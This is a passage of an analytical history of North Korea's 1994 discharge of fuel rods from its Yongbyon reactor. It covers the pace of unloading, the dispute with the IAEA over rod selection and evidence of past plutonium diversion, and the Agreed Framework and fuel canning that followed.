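North Korea had told the IAEA that the unloading would take two months, and several American and IAEA officials expected it to take much longer. On 27 May Blix reported that almost half the fuel was already out and that the work was going much faster than North Korea had indicated.

To empty a core of 7,700 rods in 60 days, the operators would have had to remove about 128 a day. That is close to the 120 a day that Albright calculated for a single machine at Calder Hall, so the two-month plan was plausible for a reactor with one machine. If "almost half" means about 3,800 rods, the actual pace was higher for any starting date consistent with the messages.

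| Unloading began | Average rods a day up to 27 May | Days needed to remove the rest at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| 4 May | about 165 | 24 |
| 8 May | about 200 | 20 |
| 12 May | about 255 | 15 |

Starting on 8 May, the two-month plan would have removed about a third of the core by 27 May and half by 7 June. The operators were about ten days ahead of that schedule, and they seem to have sped up further after the talks. Albright writes that almost all the fuel was out by about 10 June, and The Independent reported in mid-June that the operators had finished a few days earlier. To remove the remaining 3,900 rods in two weeks, they would have needed to average about 280 a day.

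Albright collected two compatible explanations from officials for the speed of the unloading. The Washington Post reported on 1 June that, according to American officials, North Korea was using a new, faster unloading machine that Western intelligence had not known about. An IAEA official said the machine had reached the reactor a few weeks before the unloading began. Another said the operators had switched to working 24 hours a day.

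The new machine suggests that North Korea had prepared for a quick discharge before it gave notice in April, but its reason is unclear. It may have wanted to get rid of evidence about 1989, to put pressure on the United States with a short deadline, as the offer of 12 May suggests, or to refuel faster. If the IAEA official was right about the delivery date, the machine could not have been used for any refuelling in 1989, so it is not evidence that the operators had time to replace the whole core then.

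The sample was lost because North Korea refused to let inspectors select rods, not because the unloading was too fast. A sample of 300 rods is about 4% of the core. Even at 280 rods a day, inspectors would have had to pull out only about 11 a day. The operators put 40 rods into each basket, so this meant taking one or two rods from each of about seven baskets.

The pace of unloading determined how long diplomats had to change North Korea's mind. Every attempt to reach an agreement took several days. Nine days passed between Pak Yong Nam's refusal on 21 May to pause the unloading and the Security Council's response, and the operators probably removed more than a fifth of the core in that time. A plan that assumed two months of unloading would have allowed for such delays. It is less clear that a slower discharge would have saved the evidence. At 128 rods a day, about a third of the fuel would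 still have been in the reactor in mid-June, when former President Jimmy Carter's visit to Pyongyang restarted negotiations. But according to Albright, North Korea did not consent to an investigation of past diversion even in the freeze that followed.

### The last week

In his letter of 27 May, Blix warned that part of the evidence was already gone because the operators had unloaded the fuel "in a pattern that has precluded" the full range of measures the IAEA required. If they continued at the same rate, he wrote, the IAEA would lose its remaining opportunity to select rods to its own standards "within days" and would then be unable to verify how much plutonium North Korea had produced. A European diplomat told the Los Angeles Times that the IAEA had about five days to reach an agreement.

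The deadline was only days away, even with more than half the core still in the reactor, because the IAEA needed rods from particular positions. By North Korea's own description, the operators were emptying the channels one group after another. This cleared whole regions of the core, and a sample from the remaining channels could not replace the rods from those regions. At 200 to 280 rods a day, the operators would have removed another 1,000 to 1,400 in the five days the diplomat mentioned, leaving only about a third of the core in place.

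The Security Council met on the evening of Monday 30 May. The record in UN Security Council's *3383rd Meeting* (1994) shows that the session opened at 9.15 and closed at 9.20. The president, Ibrahim Gambari of Nigeria, read a statement that the members had agreed on beforehand. They were "gravely concerned" by the IAEA's assessment and made three requests:

- North Korea should continue the discharge only in a way that preserved "the technical possibility of fuel measurements", in accordance with the IAEA's requirements.
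- North Korea and the IAEA should consult immediately on the technical measures needed.
- Blix should keep inspectors in the country to monitor the reactor.

The Council did not tell North Korea to stop unloading. It set no deadline and imposed no penalty, and said only that it would take the matter up again if necessary. Its wording also gave North Korea some leeway, because Pak Yong Nam had claimed on 21 May that the operators were already preserving "the technical possibility" of later measurements. The Council's demand went beyond that claim only by adding that the IAEA's requirements had to be met. The day after the Council's demand, a Pentagon spokeswoman said that the pace of removal was a concern but that she hoped for a diplomatic settlement, according to The Moscow Times' *North Korea Global Pressure Mounts*.

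Also on 31 May, Bruno Pellaud, the IAEA's deputy director general, sent North Korea three options for the rest of the discharge. The IAEA said that any of them would have prevented further damage and preserved what could still be learned about the core's history. Choi Jong Sun, the atomic energy department's director of external relations, replied on 2 June. In the reply, reproduced in the IAEA's *Communications Dated 2 and 6 June 1994 Received from the Permanent Mission* (1994), Choi wrote that the options merely repeated the demand to select and secure rods, which North Korea could "never permit" given its unique status.

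On the same day Blix informed the Security Council that the rapid unloading had made it impossible to select the rods the IAEA wanted, and that its ability to find out about past diversion was "seriously eroded". The Agency regarded this loss as irreversible. At the operators' probable pace, about two-thirds of the core was out by then. Blix added that because North Korea had also closed off the two waste sites, the IAEA could no longer provide assurance that the country had not diverted nuclear material.

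North Korea called this a "hasty conclusion". Choi complained that the IAEA team had promised to study North Korea's proposal in Vienna and send an answer, but that the Agency had reported to the Security Council before the team returned. The dates support him on this point, since Blix's letter was dated 27 May and the team left Pyongyang on the 28th. Pak Yong Nam complained on 6 June that Blix's later report made it look as though North Korea had not replied to the IAEA's latest letter. The messages of 2 June may have crossed. But the Agency had good reason to hurry, because North Korea would have removed another 1,400 to 2,000 rods during a week spent studying the proposal. Choi had also ruled out selection altogether, so little was left to negotiate except North Korea's own method.

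On 3 June the United States broke off its talks with North Korea and began to seek sanctions at the Security Council.

### What inspectors and instruments observed

No IAEA inspector was present from the start of unloading until 18 May. From then on inspectors watched the work, but North Korea did not let them select rods. Some press reports wrongly gave the impression that the reactor had been emptied with no supervision. Nuclear Monitor repeated a Dutch television report that the IAEA was not allowed to observe the refuelling and had left the country. The negotiators had left, but inspectors were still at the reactor.

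At a steady pace, about 1,500 rods would have come out before 18 May if the unloading began on 12 May, 2,000 if it began on 8 May and 2,300 if it began on 4 May. The real number may have been lower, because the operators later increased their hours. In early June North Korea stated, in a text that the IAEA circulated, that "practically the entire current refuelling exercise" was taking place in front of inspectors and cameras. This exaggerated the inspectors' presence, since on these estimates they had missed between a fifth and nearly a third of the core.

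The instruments had been there longer. North Korea's memorandum of 20 April listed six IAEA cameras, a rod counter, three radiation detectors and more than 50 metal and paper seals at the reactor and the Radiochemical Laboratory together. Its paper of 27 May describes how the equipment was arranged at the reactor. Two cameras in the reactor hall covered the core and the movements of the refuelling machine. The rods then passed to the storage pond through a transfer channel, where the counter registered them with radiation detectors and position sensors. Seals and thermoluminescent detectors, which record the radiation they receive, covered the hatches and other possible routes out. Two more cameras covered the pond building.

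This equipment let the Agency compare the number of used rods leaving the reactor with the number reaching the pond, and look for signs that the operators had taken fuel out by another route. North Korea said the equipment ran whether or not inspectors were present. It added in its paper that during the "tenth inspection" it had let the Agency replace the counter's computers, install a backup power supply and improve the lighting around the pond. North Korea counted six inspections by February 1993. Visits followed in May and August 1993 and in March 1994, so the tenth was probably the one in May 1994, and the improvements may have come only after the unloading had started.

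The IAEA reported in September that its inspectors could be "reasonably confident" that nobody had diverted any of the discharged fuel. That finding met the purpose of continuity of safeguards, but it did not establish whether the rods in the pond were the reactor's first core. To determine that, the Agency needed to know where in the core each rod had been, and a counter in the transfer channel could register a rod without identifying the fuel channel it came from. For rods removed before 18 May, the only evidence of position was the operators' own records and any images of the refuelling machine from the cameras in the reactor hall.

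## May and June 1994: the dispute over whether the evidence survived

North Korea never accepted that unloading the reactor had destroyed evidence. Throughout May and June it said its operators were removing the fuel in a way that would let the IAEA work out later where each rod had been. The IAEA answered that it could do this only by relying on records it could not check.

### The forty-rod basket method

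North Korea described its unloading method in the paper it gave the IAEA team on 27 May, which the IAEA later circulated. The refuelling machine emptied four channels at a time, normally ten rods each, into a 40-rod basket, which then went to a set place in the storage pond. The operators recorded the basket's number, how many of its rods came from each channel and where it stood in the pond. The whole core would fill about 200 baskets.

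The reconstruction would take place after North Korea had settled its dispute with the United States. Specialists would measure the gamma rays at the top and bottom of every rod in a basket, calculate how the neutron flux had varied along the channels, and compare the two to assign each rod a position. North Korea said that experiments in dry and wet conditions had proved the method.

North Korea admitted that this would take more measurements than selecting rods from the core. The increase would have been large, though a foreign ministry spokesman called it "a little". To locate a single rod, specialists would have had to take two readings of every rod in its basket, 80 in all, and a sample spread across the core would have involved most of the baskets.

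North Korean officials described different procedures. Leon Sigal's article *Understanding the Failure of the "Crime-and-Punishment" Strategy* (1997) quotes a North Korean diplomat in Vienna who claimed that the rods went into the pond "after writing the location and serial numbers on the rods". Sigal, a consultant at the Social Science Research Council in New York, based the article partly on his book *Disarming Strangers*. If the operators had marked every rod with its location, nobody would have needed gamma readings to find that location again. The paper of 27 May mentions numbers on the baskets but none on the rods.

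### The "unique status" argument

North Korea presented the method as the most it could offer given its legal position, which its foreign ministry had explained in a memorandum included in the IAEA's *Communication Dated 20 April 1994 Received from the Permanent Mission* (1994). The ministry called the suspension of its withdrawal from the NPT a provisional, unilateral step that depended on talks with the United States continuing on equal terms. It concluded that the safeguards agreement, which existed only because the NPT required one, had been "as good as suspended" since 12 June 1993, the day the withdrawal was due to take effect, and that North Korea had accepted every later inspection voluntarily.

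The ministry added three supporting arguments:

- The United States and the IAEA had recognized the unique status by their conduct. Thomas Hubbard, an American diplomat, had reportedly told North Korea in December 1993 that Washington wanted it to accept the technical requirements for continuity of safeguards, "not the agency's legal requirements". The IAEA had carried out limited inspections in 1993 and had agreed on the next one without settling its legal basis.
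- North Korea's parliament had approved the safeguards agreement on the premise that none of the NPT's depositaries, the governments that hold the treaty's official texts, would threaten the country with nuclear weapons. The United States is a depositary, and the ministry regarded the Team Spirit exercises as such a threat.
- Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, one party's material breach of a bilateral treaty entitles the other to suspend it. The ministry accused the IAEA of a breach for inventing discrepancies and then demanding special inspections because of them.

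The main argument fails because North Korea had only suspended its withdrawal from the NPT and did not claim to have left, so it still had the treaty's obligations. The IAEA took this view throughout, and its General Conference, the yearly meeting of all member states, endorsed it in October 1993. Blix gave the same reasoning in the Wilson Center's *Oral History Interview with Hans Blix* (2016), saying that if North Korea was a party to the treaty, it was also bound by the safeguards agreement.

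The claim that the IAEA breached the agreement is also weak. Article 73 provides for special inspections, so it is hard to call a request for one a violation, and North Korea's own staff had helped take the samples that revealed the discrepancies. A condition that a parliament attaches to its approval normally binds the other party only if that party accepts it.

North Korea had a better case based on how others had treated it. American officials had bargained with it over which inspections it would accept, and the IAEA had gone along with visits that fell well short of what the agreement required. North Korea could reasonably expect this to continue until a wider settlement. But the IAEA had accepted those visits to avoid losing track of the declared material, and it never conceded that North Korea owed nothing more. According to the IAEA's September report, the talks before the March inspection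 produced a list of activities but no agreement on their formal basis.

Even under its own legal theory, North Korea had little reason to refuse to set rods aside. The selected rods would have stayed in its own pond, and it could still have barred anyone from measuring them until the dispute was over. North Korea said it wanted to keep later measurement possible, and setting rods aside would have done that better than the baskets did. In reply, North Korea classified selection as already an inspection activity, but it did not identify any information that the IAEA would have gained too early.

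### The IAEA's reply and its three options

Blix reported to the Security Council and the Board of Governors that later measurements would have "no practical value", because they would depend on operators' records, which were "unverifiable", and because nobody could reconstruct the arrangement of the rods in the core. Pak Yong Nam quoted both reasons in order to dispute them.

Blix told the Board on 7 June that North Korea's proposal was not viable. Baroness Chalker, a British minister, summarized his reasoning in a written parliamentary answer. The Agency could not independently verify where the different rods had been, so it could not verify whether North Korea had diverted plutonium in earlier years. She said her government fully supported this conclusion.

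The IAEA sent three options as its own alternative on 31 May. It called them viable in its September report but did not give their terms, and neither did North Korea in its reply of 2 June, which the IAEA also circulated. The only clue is Choi Jong Sun's complaint that they repeated the demand to select and secure rods. Each option therefore probably involved selecting rods in some way, but how the options differed is unknown.

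Comments by two other officials suggest that the options may have included pausing the unloading and storing the rods differently, though neither official described the options. An American official told the Los Angeles Times (1994) in late May that North Korea had to either stop refuelling or agree with the IAEA on how to store the removed rods for analysis. Blix told the Security Council on 3 June that North Korea could have suspended the unloading at any time.

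### Testing the method on one basket

Part of North Korea's method was sound. Because the neutron flux falls towards both ends of a channel, a rod from the middle of the stack should give similar readings at both ends, and a rod from near the top or bottom should give unequal ones. The touching ends of neighbouring rods should also give matching readings. Specialists who knew that ten rods came from the same channel could probably have put most of them back in order, provided they could tell which end of each rod had been on top.

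Confirming which channel the rods came from was much harder. A calculated flux gives the rate at which a rod at a certain position gains burn-up. To predict the rod's total burn-up, specialists must multiply that rate by the time the rod spent in the running reactor. North Korea said almost all the rods had been there since 1986, but the IAEA wanted to test this claim. If specialists assumed it was true to find the positions, they could not then use the positions to check it.

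To see the problem in a single basket, suppose again that the reactor ran for 400 full-power days before the 1989 shutdown and 752 after it. The basket holds fuel from four neighbouring channels at the centre, where the middle rod of a stack gains 0.8 MWd/t of burn-up per full-power day, a rod partway along gains 0.6 and an end rod gains 0.4. A second basket holds fuel from channels further out, where the flux is about 35% weaker at every height. The table gives each rod's burn-up in MWd/t.

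| Place in the stack | Central channels, fuel from 1986 | Central channels, fuel replaced in 1989 | Outer channels, fuel from 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 922 | 602 | 602 |
| Partway | 691 | 451 | 451 |
| End | 461 | 301 | 301 |

The replacement fuel from the centre has the same burn-up as the original fuel from further out. Specialists who assumed that all the rods dated from 1986 would assign the basket of replacement fuel to the outer channels, and all 40 rods would seem to fit. Measuring both ends of each rod would not reveal the error, because burn-up varies along the stack in the same way in both baskets.

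If the operators' records also placed this basket in the outer channels, the burn-up readings would not contradict them. If the records placed it at the centre, the readings would be about a third too low, but North Korea could have blamed the uneven early flux it had already described to the IAEA. Specialists could not have checked this explanation or calculated the flux without the reactor's missing operating records.

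The method would have worked better if the operators had replaced only one of the four channels in a basket. Neighbouring channels have nearly the same flux, so the ten rods in that channel would have had about a third less burn-up than the other 30, and rearranging the rods within the basket could not have explained the difference. But the operators unloaded the core group by group in 1994. They may well have done the same in 1989, and replacing a whole group would have left no such difference.

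Measuring all 200 or so baskets would also have made a false history harder to defend. If the operators had replaced the central fuel, too many baskets would have seemed to come from further out and too few from the centre. But inspectors lacked a reliable map of the reactor's neutron flux and a reliable total for its running time, and they would have needed both to be sure.

North Korea's experiments do not resolve the objection. They may have shown that the method could find the right position for a rod that had been in the reactor for the assumed time, but they could not show that it would detect a rod that had been there for less time.

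### What the inspectors' daily checks could add

Independent evidence of which channels each basket came from would have removed most of the circularity. If inspectors had known that the replaced basket came from the centre, its low burn-up would have been evidence of newer fuel. The method would then have given the IAEA much of what it wanted, though it would have required far more measurements.

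North Korea claimed this evidence existed. Pak Yong Nam wrote on 6 June that the operators recorded the basket and channel numbers, the sequence of rods in each channel and each basket's position in the pond, and that IAEA inspectors confirmed all of this every day. Blix still called the records unverifiable. Both men could have been describing the same checks, because an inspector could have read the number on a basket, counted its rods and compared them with the operators' log without seeing which channel the machine had emptied. The cameras in the reactor hall filmed the machine's movements, but neither Pak nor the IAEA said whether the images were clear enough to identify individual channels.

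How much the checks could have helped also depends on when the rods came out. Only the cameras could have supported the records for rods unloaded before inspectors arrived on 18 May. At a steady pace, the operators would have unloaded at least 1,500 rods by then, but Sigal implies far fewer. He writes that only about 5% of the fuel, or fewer than 400 rods, was in the pond on 20 May.

If Sigal's figure is right, the operators must have removed nearly 500 rods a day over the following week for almost half the core to be out by 27 May. That is a very high rate, but the IAEA's *Statement Dated 1 June 1994 by a Spokesman for the Foreign Ministry* (1994) acknowledges that refuelling had gone rather fast "some time ago" because the operators needed to find the maximum efficiency of the refuelling machine. On these figures, inspectors were present for about 95% of the unloading.

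Inspectors were present from 18 to 27 May, but the operators may have loaded or documented the baskets differently then than they did later. On 28 May the spokesman said that the talks in Pyongyang had "supplemented and perfected" the method and that the operators had applied the new version at once. Choi wrote on 2 June that the operators were loading fuel from four channels into each basket to take account of the Agency's requirements, and were keeping extra records they did not need themselves. Pak's letter, however, describes the four-channel basket as the practice throughout.

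The daily checks could have helped most with the half of the core that the operators unloaded after the talks. Even for that half, the IAEA would have needed to compare the baskets with the reactor's operating records, which North Korea refused to let inspectors audit that summer, as the IAEA reported in September.

Documents from the time describe an ordered unloading procedure, and Blix complained that the Agency could not verify it. Some later accounts wrongly suggest that the operators kept no order. NK News' *May 30, JUCHE 82 (1994)* claims that workers dumped the rods into baskets "haphazardly—and intentionally".

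### What inspectors could have learned without the positions

The IAEA overstated its case when it said, in a passage Albright quotes, that "future measurements would be meaningless" if inspectors didn't know which part of the core the rods came from. Burn-up alone could not distinguish the two baskets in the example, but the ratio of cerium-144 to caesium-137 might have. The replacement rods gained all their burn-up after the 1989 shutdown, and the original rods only about 65% of theirs, so the replacement rods would contain about 50% more of the short-lived cerium for a similar amount of caesium.

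This comparison does not require knowing each rod's position in the reactor if the flux pattern stayed the same over the years. A stronger flux raises both isotopes in proportion, so all the original rods should have about the same ratio. If many rods in the pond had a much higher ratio, that would have suggested that some of the fuel had been replaced. North Korea's paper did not specify which isotopes its gamma readings would measure, but the rods still contained this evidence.

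North Korea's account of an uneven early flux would have weakened the test. If one side of the core had received only half the normal flux before the 1989 shutdown, original rods from that side would have had a cerium-to-caesium ratio about 20% higher than original rods from the other side, and would have looked somewhat newer than they were. Inspectors would have needed the channel records to check this explanation, because they had to know which side each rod came from. The test also would not have found a contrast between rods if the operators had replaced the whole core.

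Sigal argues that the reactor's history was "not in fact irretrievable". He reports that an American technical team went to Vienna to show the IAEA how to recover it and proposed, among other things, analysing a larger sample than the Agency had planned. He also points to the qualifications in Blix's report of 2 June, which said that the Agency could no longer select rods "in accordance with agency standards" or establish past diversion "with sufficient confidence". The American negotiator, Robert Gallucci, said the next day that "seriously eroded" did not mean destroyed.

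Sigal is right that the fuel still contained useful evidence. But North Korea had not agreed to the larger sample either, and it was offering measurements only after a political settlement, which had no date. Much of the cerium, which provided the evidence that depended least on the rods' positions, might have decayed by then.

### Whether the IAEA had already dismissed the fuel

Sigal partly supports Pak Yong Nam's complaint that the IAEA had dismissed fuel measurements before it called them essential. By February 1993, Sigal writes, the Agency believed the fuel was too old for non-destructive analysis (measurements that leave the rods intact). It did not want to wait for the next refuelling, so it pursued the two waste sites instead.

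An American official told Sigal that neither the IAEA nor the US government had done a technical analysis before reaching this view. The official also said that scientists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory found in July 1993 that the fuel still "could have told you everything you needed to know". That is probably too strong, since the rods could not have shown what happened to any missing plutonium, but it suggests that the IAEA had underestimated how much they could reveal.

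The charge of bad faith does not follow, because in February 1993 the IAEA also asked to select rods at the next unloading. Sigal also reports that inspectors had asked for a sample of rods in November 1992, and that North Korea said its refuelling machine was broken.

The charge also weakens North Korea's position, because if North Korea itself proposed the fuel check in 1993, as Pak wrote, it had less reason to refuse the selection of rods in 1994.

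### Why North Korea emptied the core

Operational need is the weakest explanation for the unloading. The fuel was old by the usual standards for this reactor, and the operators would have had to replace it eventually. But Blix told the Security Council on 3 June that there was no technical or safety reason to begin unloading in May, or to continue without a pause. Sigal agrees that North Korea had no good technical reason to remove the fuel, which could have stayed in the core indefinitely, though it may have had good technical reasons to shut the reactor down. North Korea said it was testing the unloading machine, which might explain a few days of fast work but not why the test had to happen during a dispute over the fuel.

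The record contains more evidence of bargaining. North Korea could have unloaded the reactor at any time from 1992, but it waited for more than a year after the IAEA first expected a refuelling. Sigal infers from this that North Korea wanted to trade its nuclear programme for security and for political and economic ties with the United States. It warned Washington on 2 May that unloading was about to begin, and on 12 May it offered to allow the selection of fuel rods in return for a settlement. Unloading also put pressure on the United States, because North Korea had to remove the fuel before it could extract enough plutonium for four or five bombs.

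A sample of 300 fuel rods would have contained only about 1 of the estimated 25 kilograms of plutonium in the core, so a need for plutonium does not explain North Korea's refusal to set rods aside.

North Korea's decision to let the opportunity expire is hard to explain as bargaining alone. On 2 May Gallucci proposed discussing the spent fuel at the next round of talks if North Korea delayed the unloading. On 27 May, Sigal writes, American diplomats in New York proposed resuming high-level talks. North Korea had been asking for such talks for months, but it declined because it would not segregate rods to satisfy the IAEA. Once the rods were out, it could no longer bargain over their selection.

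Concealment would explain this refusal better. If the operators had replaced much of the fuel in 1989, a properly selected sample would probably have exposed it. But a government with nothing to hide about 1989 might also have wanted to keep others guessing. Uncertainty over one or two bombs could discourage an attack, and it made access to the waste sites something North Korea could bargain with later.

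North Korea could therefore have been both bargaining and concealing, and a government that had diverted plutonium had reason to do both. The refusal makes a diversion somewhat more likely, since a North Korea that had diverted nothing would have lost little by letting inspectors select fuel rods. It is still weak evidence, because North Korea resisted almost every inspection related to its past nuclear activities, including some that had nothing to do with the reactor core.

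### The dispute over the IAEA's conduct

Sigal blames the IAEA for much of the crisis. He argues that the agency was embarrassed by its failure to detect Iraq's weapons programme and became so determined to enforce its rules that it gave North Korea's past plutonium production priority over the plutonium the country could obtain in future. At most one or two bombs' worth from past production was unaccounted for, while the core held enough for several more and two larger reactors were under construction. In Sigal's view, monitoring the fuel then in the reactor mattered most, and North Korea was willing to let inspectors do that.

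Some American officials shared these priorities. One said that the IAEA should accept the North Korean plan if the alternative was losing track of a large quantity of plutonium. The United States cabled the IAEA to send inspectors and "be the eyes of the world". Gallucci told Sigal that it was "nuts" to pin down a few kilograms from the past while North Korea accumulated hundreds in the future.

The two concerns did not always conflict. On 5 May, Gallucci himself warned North Korea that unloading the reactor without selecting fuel rods would "forever destroy" the IAEA's ability to take the measurements. He and two other American officials who had worked on the crisis later wrote a history of it, *Going Critical* (Wit, Poneman and Gallucci, 2005). According to the publisher's summary, North Korea announced its withdrawal in response to evidence of its own deception and in defiance of commitments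 it had already made. In Sigal's reading, North Korea revealed part of its programme during the same period to attract an offer, but received none.

In his defence, Blix told the Wilson Center that poor safeguards are worse than none, because their reassurance is only cosmetic. In October 1993 he had said that a state could not order inspections "a la carte". If the IAEA had accepted North Korea's claim to a unique status, any government under suspicion could have announced its withdrawal from the NPT, suspended it and then chosen its own inspections. Sigal gives this concern less weight than it deserves, although he is right that the Agency could not force North Korea to comply.

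The IAEA misjudged the timing. Sigal reports that it expected the unloading to take six months and that the CIA expected three. Both based their estimates on the number of damaged rods and on how long North Korea had taken to remove two such rods in the past. At six months, the operators would have removed only about 43 rods a day, and the IAEA could have held out for weeks with little loss. Around 20 May, Blix still thought the required measures were possible because the most important rods had not yet come out. A week later, he warned that the opportunity would be gone within days.

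The Moscow Times' *North Korea Says UN Can Verify Fuel* reports that Yun Ho Jin, North Korea's envoy in Vienna, accused the IAEA of passing up chances to check the fuel. The accusation is fair for the first days of unloading. The IAEA rejected North Korea's terms on 4 May and sent nobody to watch until mid-May, although observers could have recorded which channels the operators emptied without the IAEA accepting North Korea's ban on selecting fuel. Their notes would have given the IAEA independent evidence for the early baskets, but would not have replaced the sample, which North Korea could have allowed on any day of the unloading.

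## June 1994 to 2003: the past set aside and the rods reprocessed

The IAEA's Board of Governors responded on 10 June 1994, when almost all the fuel was out of the reactor. It found that North Korea was continuing to widen its non-compliance with the safeguards agreement, and it suspended all the Agency's help to the country except medical aid. The Moscow Times' *IAEA Set to Penalize North Korea* valued this help at about $250,000 a year. Eighteen of the Board's 35 members had sponsored the draft resolution, which said that North Korea had prevented the Agency from verifying the history of the core. China was North Korea's closest ally but did not vote in its favour. Whitaker (1994) reported in *UN nuclear agency takes first crack at N Korea* that diplomats saw this as the vote's real significance.

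### The sanctions drive and Carter's visit

The United States wanted a much heavier penalty from the Security Council. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Seek Phased N. Korea Curbs* (1994) described a plan for phased sanctions ending in a full embargo and possibly a naval blockade. The later phases could have done serious damage. Whitaker reported that North Koreans living in Japan sent home between $400 million and $1 billion a year, while the country's annual imports came to only $1.5 billion. Even the lower figure was 1,600 times the aid that the IAEA had suspended.

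The opening phase was far milder, because China could veto the whole package. According to The Independent's *Washington urges N Korea embargo*, it consisted of an arms embargo and diplomatic measures, with no economic sanctions. An American under secretary of state said on 16 June that the proposal included no international means of enforcing the embargo (Porth 1994, *U.S. Seeks Support for Arms Embargo on North Korea*).

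North Korea left the IAEA on 13 June. The IAEA's *The Withdrawal of the Democratic People's Republic of Korea from the International* (1994) reproduces a note in which the North Korean foreign minister told Washington that the Board's "sanctions" had made normal relations with the Agency impossible. The foreign ministry also announced an end to inspections for continuity of safeguards and said that the inspectors had nothing more to do in the country. The IAEA replied that the safeguards agreement remained in force despite the withdrawal.

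Both sides were also preparing for war. The Independent reported that North Korea had warned it would treat sanctions as "an act of war", and that South Korea had called up 6.6 million reservists for a civil defence exercise. In April, South Korea's defence minister had told his American counterpart that another war would wipe out the country, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2014).

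Former President Jimmy Carter met North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, in Pyongyang on 16 June and telephoned the White House with an offer. North Korea pledged to freeze its nuclear programme and dropped its objection to inspectors staying at Yongbyon. *VOA Note 23 Carters Visit to the DPRK* (2008) reports that President Clinton and his advisers were deciding that same day whether to send 50,000 troops to South Korea. On 22 June Clinton suspended the threat of sanctions and agreed to resume talks, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Fixing Jimmy Carter's Mistakes*.

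Thomas Hubbard, one of the American negotiators, told VOA (2025) that Carter's visit had lowered the chances of war. The visit did nothing to recover the reactor's history. Kim could not restore the lost sample, but he could have opened the two waste sites. In October Blix told the UN General Assembly that the Agency had made no progress in getting access to them and that valuable information about the fuel's history was "irretrievably lost" (United Nations, *General Assembly Official Records, Forty-ninth Session, 33rd Meeting*, 1994).

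North Korea therefore suffered very little for the discharge. It lost some technical aid and chose to leave the IAEA, and the Security Council never imposed the sanctions. A month after the Board's vote, North Korea was due to hold the high-level talks it had sought since before the unloading began.

### What the Agreed Framework postponed

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in Geneva on 21 October 1994. North Korea agreed to freeze its 5 MWe reactor, its fuel factory, the Radiochemical Laboratory and the two larger reactors under construction. It would store the fuel from the 1994 discharge without reprocessing it, and later let it leave the country. In return, the United States would set up an international consortium to supply two light-water reactors by a target date of 2003, and would arrange deliveries of heavy fuel oil until the first of these reactors was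 complete. American officials considered light-water reactors harder to use for weapons.

The agreement postponed the accounting for North Korea's past plutonium production. North Korea promised to take "all steps that may be deemed necessary" for the IAEA to verify the 1992 initial report, but only after the consortium had completed a "significant portion" of the reactor project. A later contract defined this as the main buildings of the first reactor, before its major systems went in. North Korea would receive the key nuclear components only after the IAEA had finished its verification.

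GAO reported that the agreement set no date for any of these steps because the United States did not want to commit to a delivery schedule. American officials expected verification to begin around 1999. By mid-1998 the consortium had begun preparing the site but had no construction schedule, and IAEA officials thought the key components were at least four years away. Any delay in construction also delayed the inspection of the evidence.

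The case for accepting this rested mainly on quantities. *Getting Back to Go* (Wolfsthal 2003), a paper on how to restore the freeze, put the potential output of the existing reactor at 6 kilograms of plutonium a year and those of the two larger reactors at 56 and 220. Together, the three could have supplied more than 50 bombs a year. The plutonium in dispute from before 1992 came to 13 kilograms at most, less than a quarter of what the middle-sized reactor alone could make in a year.

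It is less certain when the larger reactors would have started running. The US Secretary of Defense told Congress in January 1995 that North Korea had expected to complete one in 1995 and the other in 1996. North Korea told the IAEA that it had made only about half the graphite blocks for the first and none for the second. Either the reactors were further from completion than Washington believed or North Korea was hiding components, and the IAEA could not tell which. But the freeze was valuable even without counting the larger reactors. It stopped the existing reactor for eight years, during which the reactor could have made nearly 50 kilograms of plutonium, and it kept the 25 to 30 kilograms in the discharged fuel out of the reprocessing plant.

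Critics objected that the deal rewarded North Korea for breaking the rules and weakened the IAEA's authority. They said it let North Korea renegotiate its treaty obligations and withhold information about its past for years, which no other member of the NPT could do. They also expected North Korea to exploit the missing dates.

American officials admitted to GAO that they would have preferred not to wait, but said North Korea would not compromise on this point. They argued that the United States had lost little, because the agreement went beyond the NPT. The treaty allows a country to reprocess fuel under safeguards, and North Korea had now promised not to. If it refused to account for its past, it would be left with the "empty shells" of two reactors.

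This reasoning gave North Korea a motive to cooperate eventually, but later cooperation could not restore isotopes that had decayed or waste that had been altered in the meantime. According to American officials, North Korea also saw the delay as its own leverage to make the United States keep its promises. Both governments treated the evidence as something to trade later, although some of it would not last.

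The agreement's main weakness was that it did not expressly require North Korea to preserve the evidence during the delay. The State Department told its delegates to the IAEA that North Korea's duty to cooperate in monitoring the freeze included preservation "by definition", but officials conceded to GAO that the text contained no such definition and that they considered the duty "implicit". North Korea called the Agency's requests excessive and premature, and GAO found that its refusal to let verification start early was consistent with the agreed timetable. An explicit clause on preservation would have removed that defence, but North Korea probably would not have signed one, since in May it had refused even to set fuel rods aside.

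The IAEA maintained that the safeguards agreement already obliged North Korea to keep all relevant information intact, and in November 1994 the Security Council confirmed that this agreement was still binding. North Korea replied that it accepted monitoring only under its deal with the United States. In May 1995 it declined technical talks with the IAEA because its negotiations with Washington over the new reactors had stalled.

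### The corroding fuel

Albright (1994), in *North Korea's Corroding Fuel*, warned that the magnesium alloy casing of the discharged rods was corroding in the storage pond. Holes in the casing could release radioactive material and let water reach the uranium metal, which might then form uranium hydride, which can catch fire by itself in air. He expected that North Korea might cite the danger as a reason to reprocess the fuel, although better storage could have gained months or even years.

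Alvarez (2003) saw the pond in November 1994 as a member of the first official American delegation to Yongbyon. Algae covered the water, and rust from the casings had made it so cloudy that he could barely see the rods. Some of the rods had tumbled into their baskets. The filters had clogged and broken down. The North Koreans had added large amounts of lye to slow the corrosion, but lye can itself make pinhole leaks in the casing.

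The United States paid about $20 million to have the rods cleaned and sealed in steel cans, which left North Korea with no safety reason to reprocess them. The work began in April 1996. American contractors supplied the equipment and North Korea supplied the labour. Workers brushed and rinsed each rod in clean water and loaded about 20 rods into each of 400 cans, which they filled with argon and a little oxygen. The IAEA put its seals on the underwater racks that held the cans. Alvarez recalls that the work ended in October 1997, but Energy Department officials told GAO that about 95% of the fuel was in cans by the end of January 1998 and that the rest would follow that spring. GAO's dates are more reliable because it collected them during the work.

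Canning prevented further damage, but it also moved the rods out of the baskets they had left the reactor in. North Korea's proposal for reconstructing the rods' positions depended on knowing which ones had shared a basket. Wolfsthal lists records of the number of rods in each can and the weight of a quarter to a third of the cans, but not of the baskets the rods came from. If nobody recorded the baskets, canning destroyed much of the information that North Korea had said its unloading method preserved.

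### The measurements North Korea refused

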